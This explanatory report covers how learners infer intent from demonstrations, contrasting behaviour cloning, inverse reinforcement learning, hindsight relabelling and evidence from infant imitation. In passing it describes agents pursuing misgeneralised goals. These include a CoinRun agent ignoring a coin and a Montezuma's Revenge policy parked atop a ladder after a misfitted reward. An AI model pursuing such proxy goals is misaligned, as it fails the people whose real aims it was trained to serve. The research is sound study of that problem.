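# Inferring the intent behind demonstrations, and why learning from outcomes alone misreads it

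## What is the difference between an action, its outcome and the intent behind it?

Learning from demonstration, which researchers in machine learning and robotics also call imitation learning, means learning a task by watching someone else do it. Researchers use it when a task is easier to show than to specify. Most adults can drive, for example, but hardly any could write out the rules they follow. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (Osa, Pajarinen and colleagues, 2018) gives this as the main attraction for robotics, because experts who cannot program a robot can usually still demonstrate the task. Psychologists study the same ability in children and apes. In either field, the learner has to interpret what it sees, because a demonstrator's action, its outcome and the intent behind it can all differ.

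Suppose a dinner guest twists a corkscrew into a bottle of wine, pulls, snaps the cork in half and puts the bottle down. The actions are the twisting and pulling. The outcome is a bottle that is still shut, with half a cork in its neck. The intent was to pour the wine. The outcome looks nothing like that intent, yet anyone at the table knows what the guest wanted and could go and look for a better corkscrew.

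A *demonstration* is a record of an agent (anything that acts) doing a task, from which a learner is supposed to learn. The *trajectory* is the full sequence of situations and actions in it. The *outcome* is the state of the world when the demonstration ends, or the changes the agent made. The *intent* is what the demonstrator was trying to bring about, including the limits they meant to respect on the way. The guest could have opened the bottle by knocking its neck off against the sink, but that would have broken those limits. The *strategy*, which the formal literature often calls the planner, is how the agent turns goals, beliefs and available options into actions. The guest believed the corkscrew worked, saw no other opener within reach and pulled harder instead of starting again.

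A *plan outline*, which roboticists call a plan skeleton, is the ordered list of high-level steps for one task, such as fetching the corkscrew, inserting it, pulling and pouring. Fetching the corkscrew is an *instrumental step*, which the guest took only because it helps with a further goal. The crumbs are a *side effect*, a result the guest caused without aiming at it.

### The same lesson in a different kitchen

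Suppose a household robot watches the guest and then encounters a screw-cap bottle in another house, where the drawers are in different places. What it does there depends on what it learned from the demonstration.

*Behaviour cloning* trains a system to copy the demonstrator's action in each situation. The method treats the demonstration as a list of situations paired with actions, and searches for the rule whose actions differ least from the demonstrator's. The Stanford course notes *Imitation Learning* describe it as involving "no reasoning about outcomes or intentions". In the new house, a guest trained this way might not find the corkscrew, and if it did, it would try to push it into a metal cap. Even in the old house, it would repeat the bad angle and break the cork. In the notes' driving example, a system that clones an expert driving across a city learns to turn right at a particular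 intersection, but doesn't learn what to do at intersections the expert never visited.

A robot that aims for the same result by its own means is doing what psychologists call emulation. If the guest had succeeded, this robot would cope well with the screw cap, because it could use any method that opens the bottle. But the guest failed, leaving a shut bottle with a ruined cork. An *outcome-only learner*, which infers the goal from the result and has no model of how the agent chose its actions, has no obvious way to tell that this was a failure.

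A robot that worked out the intent would unscrew the cap and pour, leaving the neck of the bottle intact. But it needs some theory of what the guest is trying to do, and if that theory is wrong, it can fail more thoroughly than a clone does. If it concluded that the guest was testing corkscrews, it would ignore the wine altogether. Cloning may well be the better choice when the kitchen is unchanged, the demonstrator is competent and there are plenty of recordings.

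In *Rational Inverse Reasoning*, Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling (2025) describe behaviour cloning as still the dominant way to teach robots to handle objects. They write that it needs hundreds or thousands of demonstrations per task, and that a policy that was nearly perfect in training can fail when the layout changes or clutter is added. They attribute these problems more to a lack of abstraction than to a lack of data. A task can require many different action sequences, depending on the room, and the same sequence can serve many different tasks.

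One of their example tasks shows the distinction more clearly than the corkscrew does. A person puts utensils into a pot, upright and in order of size, first a spatula and then a brush. The motions are specific to where those two objects lay. The final scene shows two upright utensils in a pot, but not the order in which the person placed them. The robot needs the rule about size to handle a ladle and a whisk, and it can learn that rule only if it infers why the person chose that order.

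### Rewards, policies and the probability of a goal

Researchers formally describe a task using four terms. A *state* is the situation at one moment, and an *action* is what the agent does in it. A *reward function* assigns a number to how much the agent values each state or action. A *policy* gives the probability of each action in each state. Most researchers also make the Markov assumption, that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A perfect planner follows the policy with the highest expected total reward. When it is more natural to count effort or money, reward can be replaced by cost, which is reward with the sign reversed.

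Behaviour cloning estimates the policy. Inferring intent means estimating the reward function, or some other statement of the goal, and then planning new actions from it. The guest's policy is specific to one kitchen, but a reward function that rewards poured wine, penalises broken glass and slightly penalises effort applies in any kitchen, provided the robot can plan.

Bayes' rule connects what the learner sees to what it wants to know:

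P(goal | behaviour) ∝ P(behaviour | goal) × P(goal)

The left side is the probability that the demonstrator has a certain goal, given the behaviour. The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to", so the probabilities come from computing the right side for every candidate goal and rescaling the results to add up to one. P(goal) is how plausible the goal was before the behaviour was observed. For example, people at dinner want wine more often than they want cork crumbs. P(behaviour | goal), the likelihood, is how probable the behaviour would be for someone with that goal. Estimating it requires some idea of the demonstrator's strategy, such as how a person who wants wine would go about getting it. Inferring goals this way, by asking which goal would make the behaviour likely for an agent that plans, is called *inverse planning*.

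The usual way to fill in the likelihood is *Boltzmann rationality*, the assumption that better options are exponentially more likely to be chosen:

P(plan | goal) ∝ exp(−β × cost)

The parameter β (beta) sets how reliably the agent picks the lower-cost plan. At β = 0, the agent ignores cost and chooses at random. As β increases, the agent picks the lowest-cost plan more often, and in the limit it always does.

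A small calculation shows what it does. Suppose an open carton of juice stood next to the wine, and an onlooker considers two goals: the guest wants a drink of any kind, or the guest wants wine. Pouring juice costs 1 unit of effort and opening the wine costs 3. For a guest who wants any drink, both plans will do. With β = 1 their weights are exp(−1) = 0.37 and exp(−3) = 0.05, and dividing each by the sum gives an 88% chance of juice and a 12% chance of wine. A guest who wants wine has only one plan that works, so its probability is 1. The onlooker now sees the guest reach for the corkscrew. If both goals seemed equally likely beforehand, the probability that the guest wants wine in particular rises from 50% to 1 / (1 + 0.12), about 89%. Other values of β give other answers:

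| β | Chance that a guest who wants any drink opens the wine | Resulting probability that the guest wants wine in particular |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 67% |
| 0.5 | 27% | 79% |
| 1 | 12% | 89% |
| 3 | 0.2% | 99.8% |

The cork never has to come out for any of this to work. The evidence lies in the cheaper option that the guest passed over, and β sets how much that counts. (β also has no meaning apart from the units of cost: doubling every cost has the same effect as doubling β.)

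The last row is a reason for some caution. An onlooker who assumes β = 3 would be almost certain that a guest wanted wine, even if the guest had simply not noticed the juice. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) found that overestimating β is particularly harmful to the inferred reward, and that estimating β from the person's behaviour helps to avoid this.

*Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) derives the exponential formula from the assumption that a person's choices fall short of the best possible reward by some fixed amount on average. Many probability distributions fit that description. The one with maximum entropy, meaning the one that builds in no further assumptions, is the Boltzmann distribution, and each size of shortfall corresponds to exactly one β. The formula is therefore a reasonable default for an observer who knows little about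 the person, but it is not a finding about how people choose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) describes an alternative common in marketing research, the random-utility model, in which people always take the option they value most but their valuations vary randomly. It argues that inferring people's values accurately will take richer models of their limits.

Even so, *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) calls this default the standard model of human decision-making. The paper concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers infer a reward function from people's choices between pairs of a language model's outputs. The standard practice is to use a single β for all the feedback, but the paper proposes varying β with how reliable each judgement is likely to be.

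### From copying drivers to inferring rewards

In *An Invitation to Imitation*, Bagnell (2015) traces the idea of recovering an objective from behaviour to Kalman's 1964 work in control theory, where it was known as inverse optimal control. The early successes in machine learning, though, came from copying behaviour, and the best known was a self-driving van.

ALVINN (Autonomous Land Vehicle In a Neural Network) was a small network at Carnegie Mellon University that turned camera images into steering directions. Only its later version learned by watching a driver, though histories often describe ALVINN in general that way. In the original 1988 paper, *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the network on 1,200 simulated road images, each labelled with the correct curvature. It then drove a 400-metre path through the campus woods at half a metre per second. His later paper, *Efficient Training of Artificial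 Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, describes a version that learned from a human driver in about five minutes and drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

Learning from a human driver raised a problem that learning from simulated roads had not. A good driver stays in the middle of the lane, so the network never saw how to get back there. To address this, Pomerleau used a computer to shift each camera image sideways, creating 14 extra views as if the van were out of position, and corrected the steering direction for each.

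Bagnell explains why the problem is general. A clone's small mistake takes it somewhere the demonstrator never went, where it makes more mistakes. If it errs with probability ε at each of T decisions, it would ideally make about Tε mistakes, but the guarantee is only of the order of T²ε, so a drive twice as long can bring four times the mistakes. In a driving game, a clone failed three or four times a lap, and no amount of extra recorded driving made it perform as well as a method called DAgger. DAgger lets the learner drive, records what the teacher would have done in each situation the learner reaches, and retrains on all the data collected so far. With DAgger, failures fell to nearly zero.

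DAgger achieves that result without inferring why the teacher steers as they do. It collects better examples to copy, and needs a teacher on call to supply them, so drift is a weak reason to infer goals. Another failure in the 1988 paper is more relevant. At a fork in the road, ALVINN could favour two different directions at once and swing between them. Both were good road-following, but the right one depended on where somebody wanted to go, and the network had no representation of a destination, though Pomerleau hoped to add a map.

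Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the alternative as a machine learning problem: given an agent's behaviour and a model of its environment, find the reward function it is optimising. This is *inverse reinforcement learning*, or IRL. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, supplied the first algorithms. They called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task", as quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*. They also encountered a problem that remains today: many reward functions fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere fits any behaviour, because it makes every action equally good. Ng and Russell preferred reward functions under which the observed policy beats other policies by the widest margin. They presented this as a natural heuristic,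 but it is only a heuristic.

Later methods allowed for this ambiguity in different ways. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) assumes that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which for the driver crossing a city might be speed limits and stop signs. Its algorithm produces a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert under the expert's unknown reward function, even if it never finds that function. Ramachandran and Amir (2007) used Bayes' rule to infer a probability distribution over reward functions instead of choosing one.

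Zandonati and colleagues keep the Bayes' rule and Boltzmann likelihood of this older work, but their candidate goals are short computer programs. A vision-language model (one that takes in both images and text) writes these programs after seeing one to three demonstrations.

Ng and Russell's algorithms assume that the observed behaviour is optimal. This assumption is itself a model of how the demonstrator chooses actions, and a strict one, since it would imply that the dinner guest's broken cork was part of the best available plan. This report examines the thesis that a learner can work out what a demonstrator was trying to do only if it has both a record of what the demonstrator's actions achieved and a model of how the demonstrator chooses them.

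## Why does a learner that looks only at outcomes misread intent?

Someone who puts a coin into a coffee machine gets an espresso, but also loses the coin and uses some water and electricity. Compagno (2024), in *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models*, uses this case to argue that a complete list of an action's effects doesn't reveal which of them the person wanted. These effects occur together every time, so watching more people buy coffee doesn't help distinguish the intended effects from the rest.

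Effects also come in chains. Sport makes people lose weight, which makes them fit, which helps them live longer. Sport may also win them medals. An observer who guesses that a runner wants to be fit could have stopped too late in the chain (she only wants to lose weight), too early (she wants a long life) or on the wrong branch (she wants the medals).

The general argument against outcome-only learning goes like this:

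1. The outcome of a demonstration depends on the demonstrator's goal, strategy and beliefs, on the circumstances, and on luck.
2. Different combinations of these can produce the same outcome, so many goals fit any one outcome.
3. To choose among those goals with Bayes' rule, a learner needs a model of strategy, as the onlooker did with the wine and the juice.
4. A learner with no such model has to fill the gap somehow, and in effect it assumes that whatever happened was what the demonstrator wanted.

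The last step is a claim more about practice than about logic. A learner could treat every goal that fits the outcome as equally likely, but then it would learn very little, and it would still rule out the true goal whenever the demonstrator failed. Assuming that people want what they get is at least a usable rule, but it is a crude model of strategy because it assumes that people never fail, get lucky or accept results they don't want.

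*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intent more carefully. Roughly, an agent intended an outcome if it would be just as happy with another action, were that action certain to bring about the same outcome. Alice waters her plants to make them grow, and if they were certain to grow anyway, she wouldn't bother. The definition depends on what Alice would do in a situation that never arose, which a record of results doesn't contain.

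### Five misreadings

In one of Ward and colleagues' examples, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He would still want to start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, but not if he were going to get the insurance money anyway, so the money was his aim and the car's destruction was a side effect. A learner that looks only at outcomes has no reason to treat the car's destruction differently from the payout, because both resulted from the fire.

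Instrumental steps are harder to spot because the demonstrator chose them. Suppose Alice picks vegetables over ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, point out that she may enjoy vegetables or may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she dislikes them, an assistant that assumes she enjoys them will keep cooking vegetables when it should be looking for a healthier ice cream.

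They prove that this mistake can be as bad as possible. In their example, an agent spends most of its time in a waiting state that gives no reward. To reach its goal, it must pass through an intermediate state with a reward of -1. The goal gives a large reward, and then the agent returns to waiting. Suppose the goal's reward is 20 and each wait lasts about 100 steps. Each cycle then yields a total reward of 19 over about 102 steps, or about 0.19 per step.

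Now suppose a learner notices that people value the intermediate state and assigns that state a reward of 1 instead of −1. By its estimate, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while going round earns about 0.21. So it stays, and by the person's real standards it loses 1 at every step, the worst any policy can do. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect once the reward is large enough and the waits are long enough. The theorem covers only this three-state example, but they expect similar trouble wherever an agent can rarely revisit its goal and can stay at a step on the way.

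*Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025), a set of lecture notes, describes an experiment with the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to get to a key. People compared short clips of play, and researchers fitted a reward function to their choices. The resulting policy climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. The fitting procedure's model of how people choose wrongly assumed that they judged a clip only by the rewards inside it, when people also care about where a clip leaves the player. The notes describe a newer model that adds the value of the clip's last state to its score.

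Failures are the misreading that the broken cork illustrated. Ward and colleagues have a grimmer case, a robotic surgeon operating on a patient who will certainly die without surgery and will probably die with it. The patient dies. Judged by its result, the operation looks like a way of killing someone. But a surgeon who wanted the patient dead could have done nothing, so the decision to operate is good evidence of the opposite aim. (Reading failures in general takes a model of how planning goes wrong, which is a separate problem.)

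An outcome can mislead a learner even when the demonstrator wanted it, if it came about by luck. In a much-discussed philosophical example, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be the uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead but did not intend to run anyone over, so someone who inferred his plan from the result would get it wrong.

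Luck measurably lowers the returns of a learner that imitates successes. Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, describe a gambling task with three actions, which the recorded players chose equally often. One action always pays 1. Another pays 1 half the time but loses 2.5 on average. A learner that aims to earn 1 imitates the episodes that earned 1, and players took this gamble in a third of them. The learner therefore gambles a third of the time, and its average return is ⅓ × (−2.5) + ⅔ × 1 = −0.17. More data doesn't help, because selecting only the winning episodes always leaves out the gamble's losses. Paster and colleagues instead group episodes by what the player controlled and use each group's average return. With this method, their learner earned the full 1.

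Finally, a learner that looks only at outcomes misses limits on how a person will act. Suppose a visitor walks to a friend's front door along a path that goes around the lawn. She ends up at the door, as she would have if she had cut across the grass, so only her route gives any sign that she was respecting a rule about the lawn. Suppose also that crossing the lawn takes 2 units of effort and the path takes 4. With β = 1, a visitor who knows of no rule takes the path only 12% of the time, while one who respects the rule always takes it. One such walk favours the rule by about 8 to 1, and three walks favour it by about 590 to 1.

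*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) turns this reasoning into an algorithm. It looks for the constraint that rules out the largest share of the routes the learner expected, weighted by their likelihood, without ruling out any route a demonstrator took. The algorithm must be given the rest of the person's reward function. If the visitor keeps to the path because they like the flowers along it, and the reward function omits this, the algorithm will wrongly infer a rule against crossing the grass. And if even one demonstrator crosses the grass once, it will drop the rule.

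According to *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (2025), even methods that infer a limit from the whole trajectory recover a larger region than the limit itself. If an expert robot avoids a tree, the learner infers the region from which that robot could no longer avoid hitting it. The size of this region depends on how quickly the expert can turn or stop, so a clumsier robot that relied on the same region would start to brake too late.

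### Was the cracker box in the way?

*Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) studies this kind of ambiguity in videos of people cooking. In one example, a person moves a cracker box into a storage area and then puts a bowl on the stove. The person may have wanted the box in storage, or the box may have been between the bowl and the stove, and storage was a convenient place to put it. The final scene and the list of high-level actions are the same in either case.

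The path of the box can separate the two. Huang and colleagues' system considers two explanations for each object that a person moves: the object's new place is part of the goal, or the person was clearing the way for a later movement. It then compares the path the object took with the cheapest path that would have served each purpose:

P(path | explanation) ∝ exp(−(cost of path taken + cheapest cost still to go)) / exp(−cheapest cost from the start)

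Moving a box out of the bowl's route takes only a small push. If the person carries it all the way to storage, the extra distance is evidence against the idea that they were clearing the way. If the box was never on the bowl's route, that explanation is ruled out. To estimate the most efficient paths, the system tracks the objects in three dimensions and runs a motion planner that steers each one around the others.

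The researchers designed 24 tasks around cooking tomato soup or spam. In each task, a cracker box, a mustard bottle or a sugar box initially blocked one of the steps, and in half of the tasks the goal also included a new place for that object. Four demonstrations of each task made 96 videos. The table gives the main results. Precision is the share of the facts a method listed that belonged to the goal, and recall is the share of the goal's facts that the method listed.

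| Method | Precision | Recall | Whole goal exactly right |
|---|---|---|---|
| List everything true in the final frame | 0.31 | 0.98 | 0% |
| List everything the person changed | 0.74 | 0.96 | 24% |
| Best earlier method | 0.76 | 0.94 | 26% |
| Huang and colleagues, without "clearing the way" | 0.90 | 0.84 | 29% |
| Huang and colleagues, full system | 0.88 | 0.91 | 47% |

The method that used only the final frame found nearly every part of every goal but never got a whole goal right, because it also included everything else that happened to be true in that frame. The full system's gain of "over 20%" is 21 percentage points, from 26% for the earlier method to 47%. That comparison slightly favors the full system, since the earlier method had to learn from fewer than 50 videos. The drop from 47% to 29% is better evidence, because the researchers removed only the "clearing the way" explanation.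 The full system still got more than half of the goals wrong.

When the 2019 system inferred the intent correctly, a robot could pursue the same goal without copying unnecessary steps. One video showed someone moving a sugar box and cooking spam. A robot arm in a different kitchen then cooked the spam but left the sugar box alone, because nothing there needed clearing. The system could choose only from a fixed list of possible subgoals. Newer systems, such as the program-writing system of Zandonati and colleagues, generate their own candidates.

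A simplified version of the cracker-box case shows where the evidence comes from. Suppose an onlooker considers two goals. Goal 1 is "bowl on stove". Goal 2 is "bowl on stove and box in storage", with a prior probability of 0.25. Under goal 2, only the plan that puts the box in storage works, so its probability is 1. Under goal 1, the person has three plans, whose costs depend on where the box started:

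| | Box blocks the bowl | Box stands clear |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of moving the box to storage | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of moving the box to the counter | 5 | 5 |
| Cost of leaving the box where it is | 9 (reaching around it) | 2 |
| P(box to storage, given goal 1), with β = 1 | 0.495 | 0.045 |
| Resulting probability of goal 2 | 0.40 | 0.88 |

When the box blocks the bowl, a person who cares only about the bowl will almost certainly move the box, and could as easily put it in storage as on the counter. Bayes' rule then gives goal 2 a probability of 0.25 / (0.25 + 0.75 × 0.495) = 0.40. When the box isn't in the way, moving it is wasted effort for anyone who doesn't want it in storage, so the probability of goal 2 rises to 0.88. Both scenes end with the bowl on the stove and the box in storage, so a learner that looks only at outcomes can't tell them apart.

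The starting position of the box matters only to a learner that expects people to avoid unnecessary effort. If a learner watches the whole video, including the starting positions, but sets β to 0, it expects people to pick plans at random. Each of the three plans then has a probability of one third in both scenes, and the learner assigns goal 2 a probability of 0.50 in both.

### Relabelling failures as successes

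Some training methods deliberately treat whatever happened as the goal, because this produces training data with little extra effort. Suppose a robot tries to push a block into the left corner of a table but pushes it into the right corner instead. Its developers can relabel the episode as a successful demonstration of pushing a block into the right corner. This is called hindsight relabelling, and its best-known version, Hindsight Experience Replay, dates from 2017. In a common variant, the robot then imitates the relabelled episodes, treating each action as if it were optimal for reaching the outcome that followed.

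Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) showed in *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* that this variant amounts to two operations. It averages the actions the agent took in a given situation, whichever task it was attempting, and then gives more weight to the actions that tended to produce the desired outcome. The reweighting improves the policy, but the averaging can make it worse because it discards information about what the agent was trying to do.

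Suppose an agent practises tasks A and B equally often and has two moves. Move 1 achieves A 70% of the time and B the other 30%. Move 2 achieves B 40% of the time and otherwise achieves nothing. The agent already uses the best move for each task, move 1 for A and move 2 for B. Its developers then pool all the episodes and relabel each by its outcome. Move 1 led to B in 15% of the episodes, and move 2 led to B in 20%, so an agent that imitates these successes at B will use move 1 for B 43% of the time. Its success rate at B falls from 40% to about 36%. If A had come up nine times as often as B, the rate would fall to about 31%.

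Eysenbach and colleagues give an example in which the relabelled policies receive about 13% less reward than the policies that generated the data. They also prove that repeating the procedure can keep making the policies worse, even with unlimited data.

Their correction compares how often each move appears in the relabelled episodes for B with how often it appears overall, and uses the ratio to adjust what the agent previously did when its task was B. In the example, the agent would stay with move 2. On standard benchmark tasks, the correction's median gain was only 3%. When the researchers skewed the mix of actions or goals in the data, the median gains were 149% and 62% respectively. So the original method is often fine, and the researchers suspect the usual benchmarks happen to suit it. The correction also needs a record of which task the agent was attempting in each episode, which is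 available in a robot's training log but usually missing from a video of a person cooking.

Relabelling is still used, with good results. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies it to failed runs by language-model agents, which browse websites and operate software tools. An agent asked to find a supplier below a certain price might compare seven and choose one that charges slightly more. The run fails, but it is a good demonstration of comparing suppliers. One model writes a new request that the run does satisfy, and a second, independently trained model must confirm the match. Adding these runs to the training data raised success rates by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points over training on successes alone. *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also uses relabelling on robots. When a robot can't yet do a task, it trains on whatever its failed attempts did accomplish, so that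 the progress carries over.

These results don't count against the argument, because Ding isn't trying to infer the agent's intent, and the original request is already recorded. Any goal that the actions would serve can be used as practice material, but helping the person looking for a supplier requires knowing the price limit. Ding's system also discards runs with serious reasoning errors before relabelling the rest, so it judges how the agent did the task as well as the outcome.

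### When is the outcome enough?

A passenger who gets into a lift and presses 7 wants to go to the seventh floor, and an observer can infer this without a theory of how the passenger plans. The possible goals form a short, known list, and each has its own button. Almost everyone can press the button they mean to, and there are no hidden limits on how to press it. An outcome-only learner will do well under those conditions. Huang and colleagues concede something similar about simple navigation, where people usually end up where they meant to go.

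Imitating past successes can also fail when those successes depended on luck. Paster and colleagues prove that a learner that does this can reliably reproduce an outcome only if knowing the outcome gives no extra information about the chance events along the way. *Dichotomy of Control* (2022) notes that such methods became popular particularly for predictable environments with near-expert demonstrations.

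Russo (2026) gives a result more favourable to learning from outcomes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*. He analyses the practice of collecting attempts and imitating only the successful ones, which is now routine in training language models. He proves that with a single, correct definition of success, exact imitation of the successes never lowers the success rate, even when luck plays a part. Eysenbach and colleagues' problem does not arise because there is only one task, so there is nothing to average. But the gain may be tiny. If two options succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time and an agent has been choosing between them at random, imitating its successes raises its success rate from 50% to 50.005%.

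The guarantee no longer holds when the definition of success is only a proxy for the real aim. Russo imagines 100 options, of which 99 give rewards that vary widely and average 0.5, and one reliably gives about 0.9. Counting an attempt as a success when its reward exceeds a moderately high threshold helps the learner find the reliable option. Setting the threshold too high favours the volatile options, which occasionally give larger rewards, and the learner ends up worse off than when it started.

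In all these cases, somebody has supplied the missing information beforehand. The lift's designers decided what the buttons mean, and in Russo's theorem the definition of success is given. "The passenger can press the right button" is also a model of strategy, though a very simple one. So a learner still needs such a model, but the model can be simple and can sit outside the learning algorithm.

An observer might try to avoid the model by experimenting. Compagno suggests interfering with one effect of an action to see whether people still take it. If athletes train less when they are banned from entering competitions, medals were among their reasons for training. Ward and colleagues apply the same idea to CoinRun, a video game in which a coin normally sits at the far right of each level. An agent trained on those levels runs to the right and collects the coin every time, so it seems to want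 the coin. When researchers put the coin directly in front of it, the agent carried on to the end of the level. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, changed course to get the coin, so by this test only the second agent intended to get it.

Experiments like these give information that passive watching cannot, but they still depend on an assumption about how the agent chooses its actions. Ward and colleagues prove that their test matches an agent's real reasons if the agent always does what is best in the changed situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. An athlete who kept training out of habit after the ban would look like someone who had never cared about medals.

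### Learning from a single snapshot

An observer who sees only the outcome can still learn about intent if she models how people act. In the cracker-box example, suppose she arrives after the cooking is over and finds the bowl on the stove and the box in storage. She doesn't know whether the box had been in the way, and thinks both possibilities equally likely. If she keeps the same model of how people avoid effort, she can average over the two, which makes P(storage | goal 1) about 0.27 and the probability of goal 2 about 0.55. She is less sure than someone who watched, but she has learned something without assuming, as a learner that models only outcomes would, that the box is in storage because somebody wanted it there.

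Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, built a learner on this principle. In their example, a robot enters a room where Alice has been going about her business. It has seen none of her actions, but there is an unbroken vase in the middle of the floor. If Alice didn't mind breaking vases, she would probably have walked through this one by now, so she probably does mind. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* gives a similar example: if a spotless carpet and a paved path lead to the same place, people have evidently been avoiding the carpet.

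Formally, the learner adds up the probabilities of all the histories that could have led to what it sees:

P(snapshot | reward) = sum of P(history | reward) over every history that ends in the snapshot

The learner assigns each history a probability by assuming that Alice is Boltzmann-rational. It then looks for the reward function that makes the snapshot most likely.

This worked for more than vases in small simulated rooms. The robot saw two apples in a basket that had started empty, inferred that Alice was collecting apples, and collected more. In another room, a toy train was running and one of two batteries was gone. The robot inferred that Alice wanted the train to keep running and didn't mind using up batteries, so it put in the second one when the train needed it. Robots told only to avoid changing things let the train run down when their instructions didn't mention it.

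In one room, the method failed because the vase stood far from any route Alice would sensibly have taken. Its survival was therefore no evidence that she cared about it, and the robot walked through it. A robot with a simple rule against changing things would have avoided the vase. Oddly, Shah and colleagues' robot did better when it didn't know where Alice had started, because it then considered routes on which she would have had to avoid the vase.

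All of this took place in tiny grid worlds where the robot already knew how the world worked and which features mattered. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed both requirements by having the learner build its own models and simulate backwards from what it saw. Given a single state from an expert's performance, the algorithm could reproduce a specific skill in a simulated robot.

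The inference is still only as good as the robot's assumptions about Alice. Shah and colleagues tested what happens when the robot is wrong about how long she has been at work. If it assumes too short a time, it learns little, because a couple of actions could have served many goals. If it assumes far too long a time, it still correctly infers that she wants the vase intact, but it wrongly concludes that she doesn't care much about apples, because someone who did would have picked many more than two in 100 steps.

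## Do people copy results, copy actions or infer intentions?

Young children who watch an adult can copy the actions, reproduce the result (emulation) or infer what the adult intended. After an ordinary, successful demonstration, all three usually lead to the same behaviour. To tell them apart, psychologists use unusual demonstrations, such as ones where the adult fails, has an accident, uses a strange method or adds a pointless step.

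Researchers disagree about the word "imitation". Some reserve it for copying that involves understanding the demonstrator's goal, as Huang and Charman (2005) explain in *Gradations of emulation learning in infants' imitation of actions on objects*. Others use it for any copying of body movements, which is the meaning used here.

### Showing children only the failures

Meltzoff (1995), in *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, tested 40 children aged 18 months with five objects he had built for the study, so none of the children had seen them before. One was a dumbbell-shaped toy that came apart if you pulled hard, and another was a loop that fitted over a prong. Some children saw an adult complete the intended act with each object three times. Others saw the adult try and fail three times, in a different way each time. The loop, for example, fell to the left of the prong, then to the right,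 then below it. The adult showed no disappointment and never mentioned the task. Each child then had 20 seconds with each object.

One of the two control groups saw no demonstration. The other saw the adult handle the objects for just as long without attempting anything in particular, such as sliding the loop along the edge of the screen that held the prong. Each of the four groups had ten children, so each had 50 chances to produce an intended act.

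| What the children saw | Intended acts, out of 50 |
|---|---|
| The adult succeeding | 38 |
| The adult trying and failing | 40 |
| The adult handling the objects aimlessly | 10 |
| No demonstration | 12 |

The children who saw only failures could not have been copying the result, because they never saw it. Copying the actions would have meant dropping the loop on the table. Children could copy pointless movements, since nine of the ten who watched the aimless handling reproduced some of it.

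Meltzoff then tested, with 60 more children, whether the movements alone would suggest the goal. Half saw a person's hand slip off the end of the dumbbell while pulling it, and half saw mechanical pincers do the same. Both groups watched closely, but 60% of the children who saw the hand pulled the dumbbell apart afterwards, compared with 10% of those who saw the pincers.

Other psychologists suspected that infants could work out the intended act from the objects themselves. In *Infants' Behavioral Reenactment of "Failed Attempts"*, Huang, Heyes and Charman (2002) repeated the experiment with 40 infants aged about 19 months and added a group that saw each object before and after the act, with a cardboard screen hiding the act itself. These infants produced 48% of the intended acts, against 54% for infants who saw failures and 76% for those who saw successes. The differences between the three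 groups were not statistically significant, but with only ten infants in each, this is weak evidence that the groups were alike. The before-and-after group had also seen the finished result, which the failure group had not. A second experiment removed this difference by showing infants the relevant parts close together, with no attempt and no finished result. These infants produced as many intended acts as those who saw failures.

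The order of the infants' actions is also a problem for Meltzoff's account. Infants who understood the goal should have gone straight to it, and Meltzoff reported that those in his study did, in about five seconds. But in the 2002 study, only 32% of first actions were the intended act after infants saw a failed attempt, compared with 60% after they saw a success. Many infants did something else first and performed the intended act later, as they might if they were finding out what the object could do.

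Huang and Charman digitally erased the adult from the videos. Infants of about 17 months saw a stick rise by itself, move towards a box and come down beside the button. They then pressed the button with the stick, and completed the other acts, about as often as infants who saw the objects move by themselves to a successful result. In an earlier experiment, infants did much worse when the video showed the adult's movements but not the moving object.

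In terms of Bayes' rule, these results suggest that children in Meltzoff's task may rely largely on P(goal), what they already expect people to do with such objects, and less on a theory of how the adult acts. There aren't many things to do with a loop and a prong. The mechanical pincers are the best evidence that seeing a person matters, but Meltzoff tried them only with the dumbbell, which stays in one piece throughout a failed attempt and so reveals little about the goal. For the other four objects, the movement of the parts may be enough to suggest the goal without a person.

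Meltzoff thought the children might have seen the adult's behaviour as having a goal without attributing any mental state to him. Seeing the goal would be enough for a learner that only needs to know what the adult was trying to achieve.

### Accidents and detours

Carpenter, Akhtar and Tomasello (1998), in *Fourteen- to 18-month-old infants differentially imitate intentional and accidental actions*, kept the result the same and varied whether an adult's actions seemed intentional. Twenty infants watched the adult perform pairs of actions on objects, each pair followed by an interesting result. She said "There!" after actions meant to look intentional and "Woops!" after those meant to look accidental. The infants copied almost twice as many of the intentional actions as the accidental ones.

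A learner that looked only at outcomes would have no reason to prefer one kind of action to the other, because both came before the interesting result. But a simpler explanation than reading intentions is that infants copy whatever an adult sounds pleased about. Carpenter and her colleagues concluded only that infants "may understand something about the intentions of other persons".

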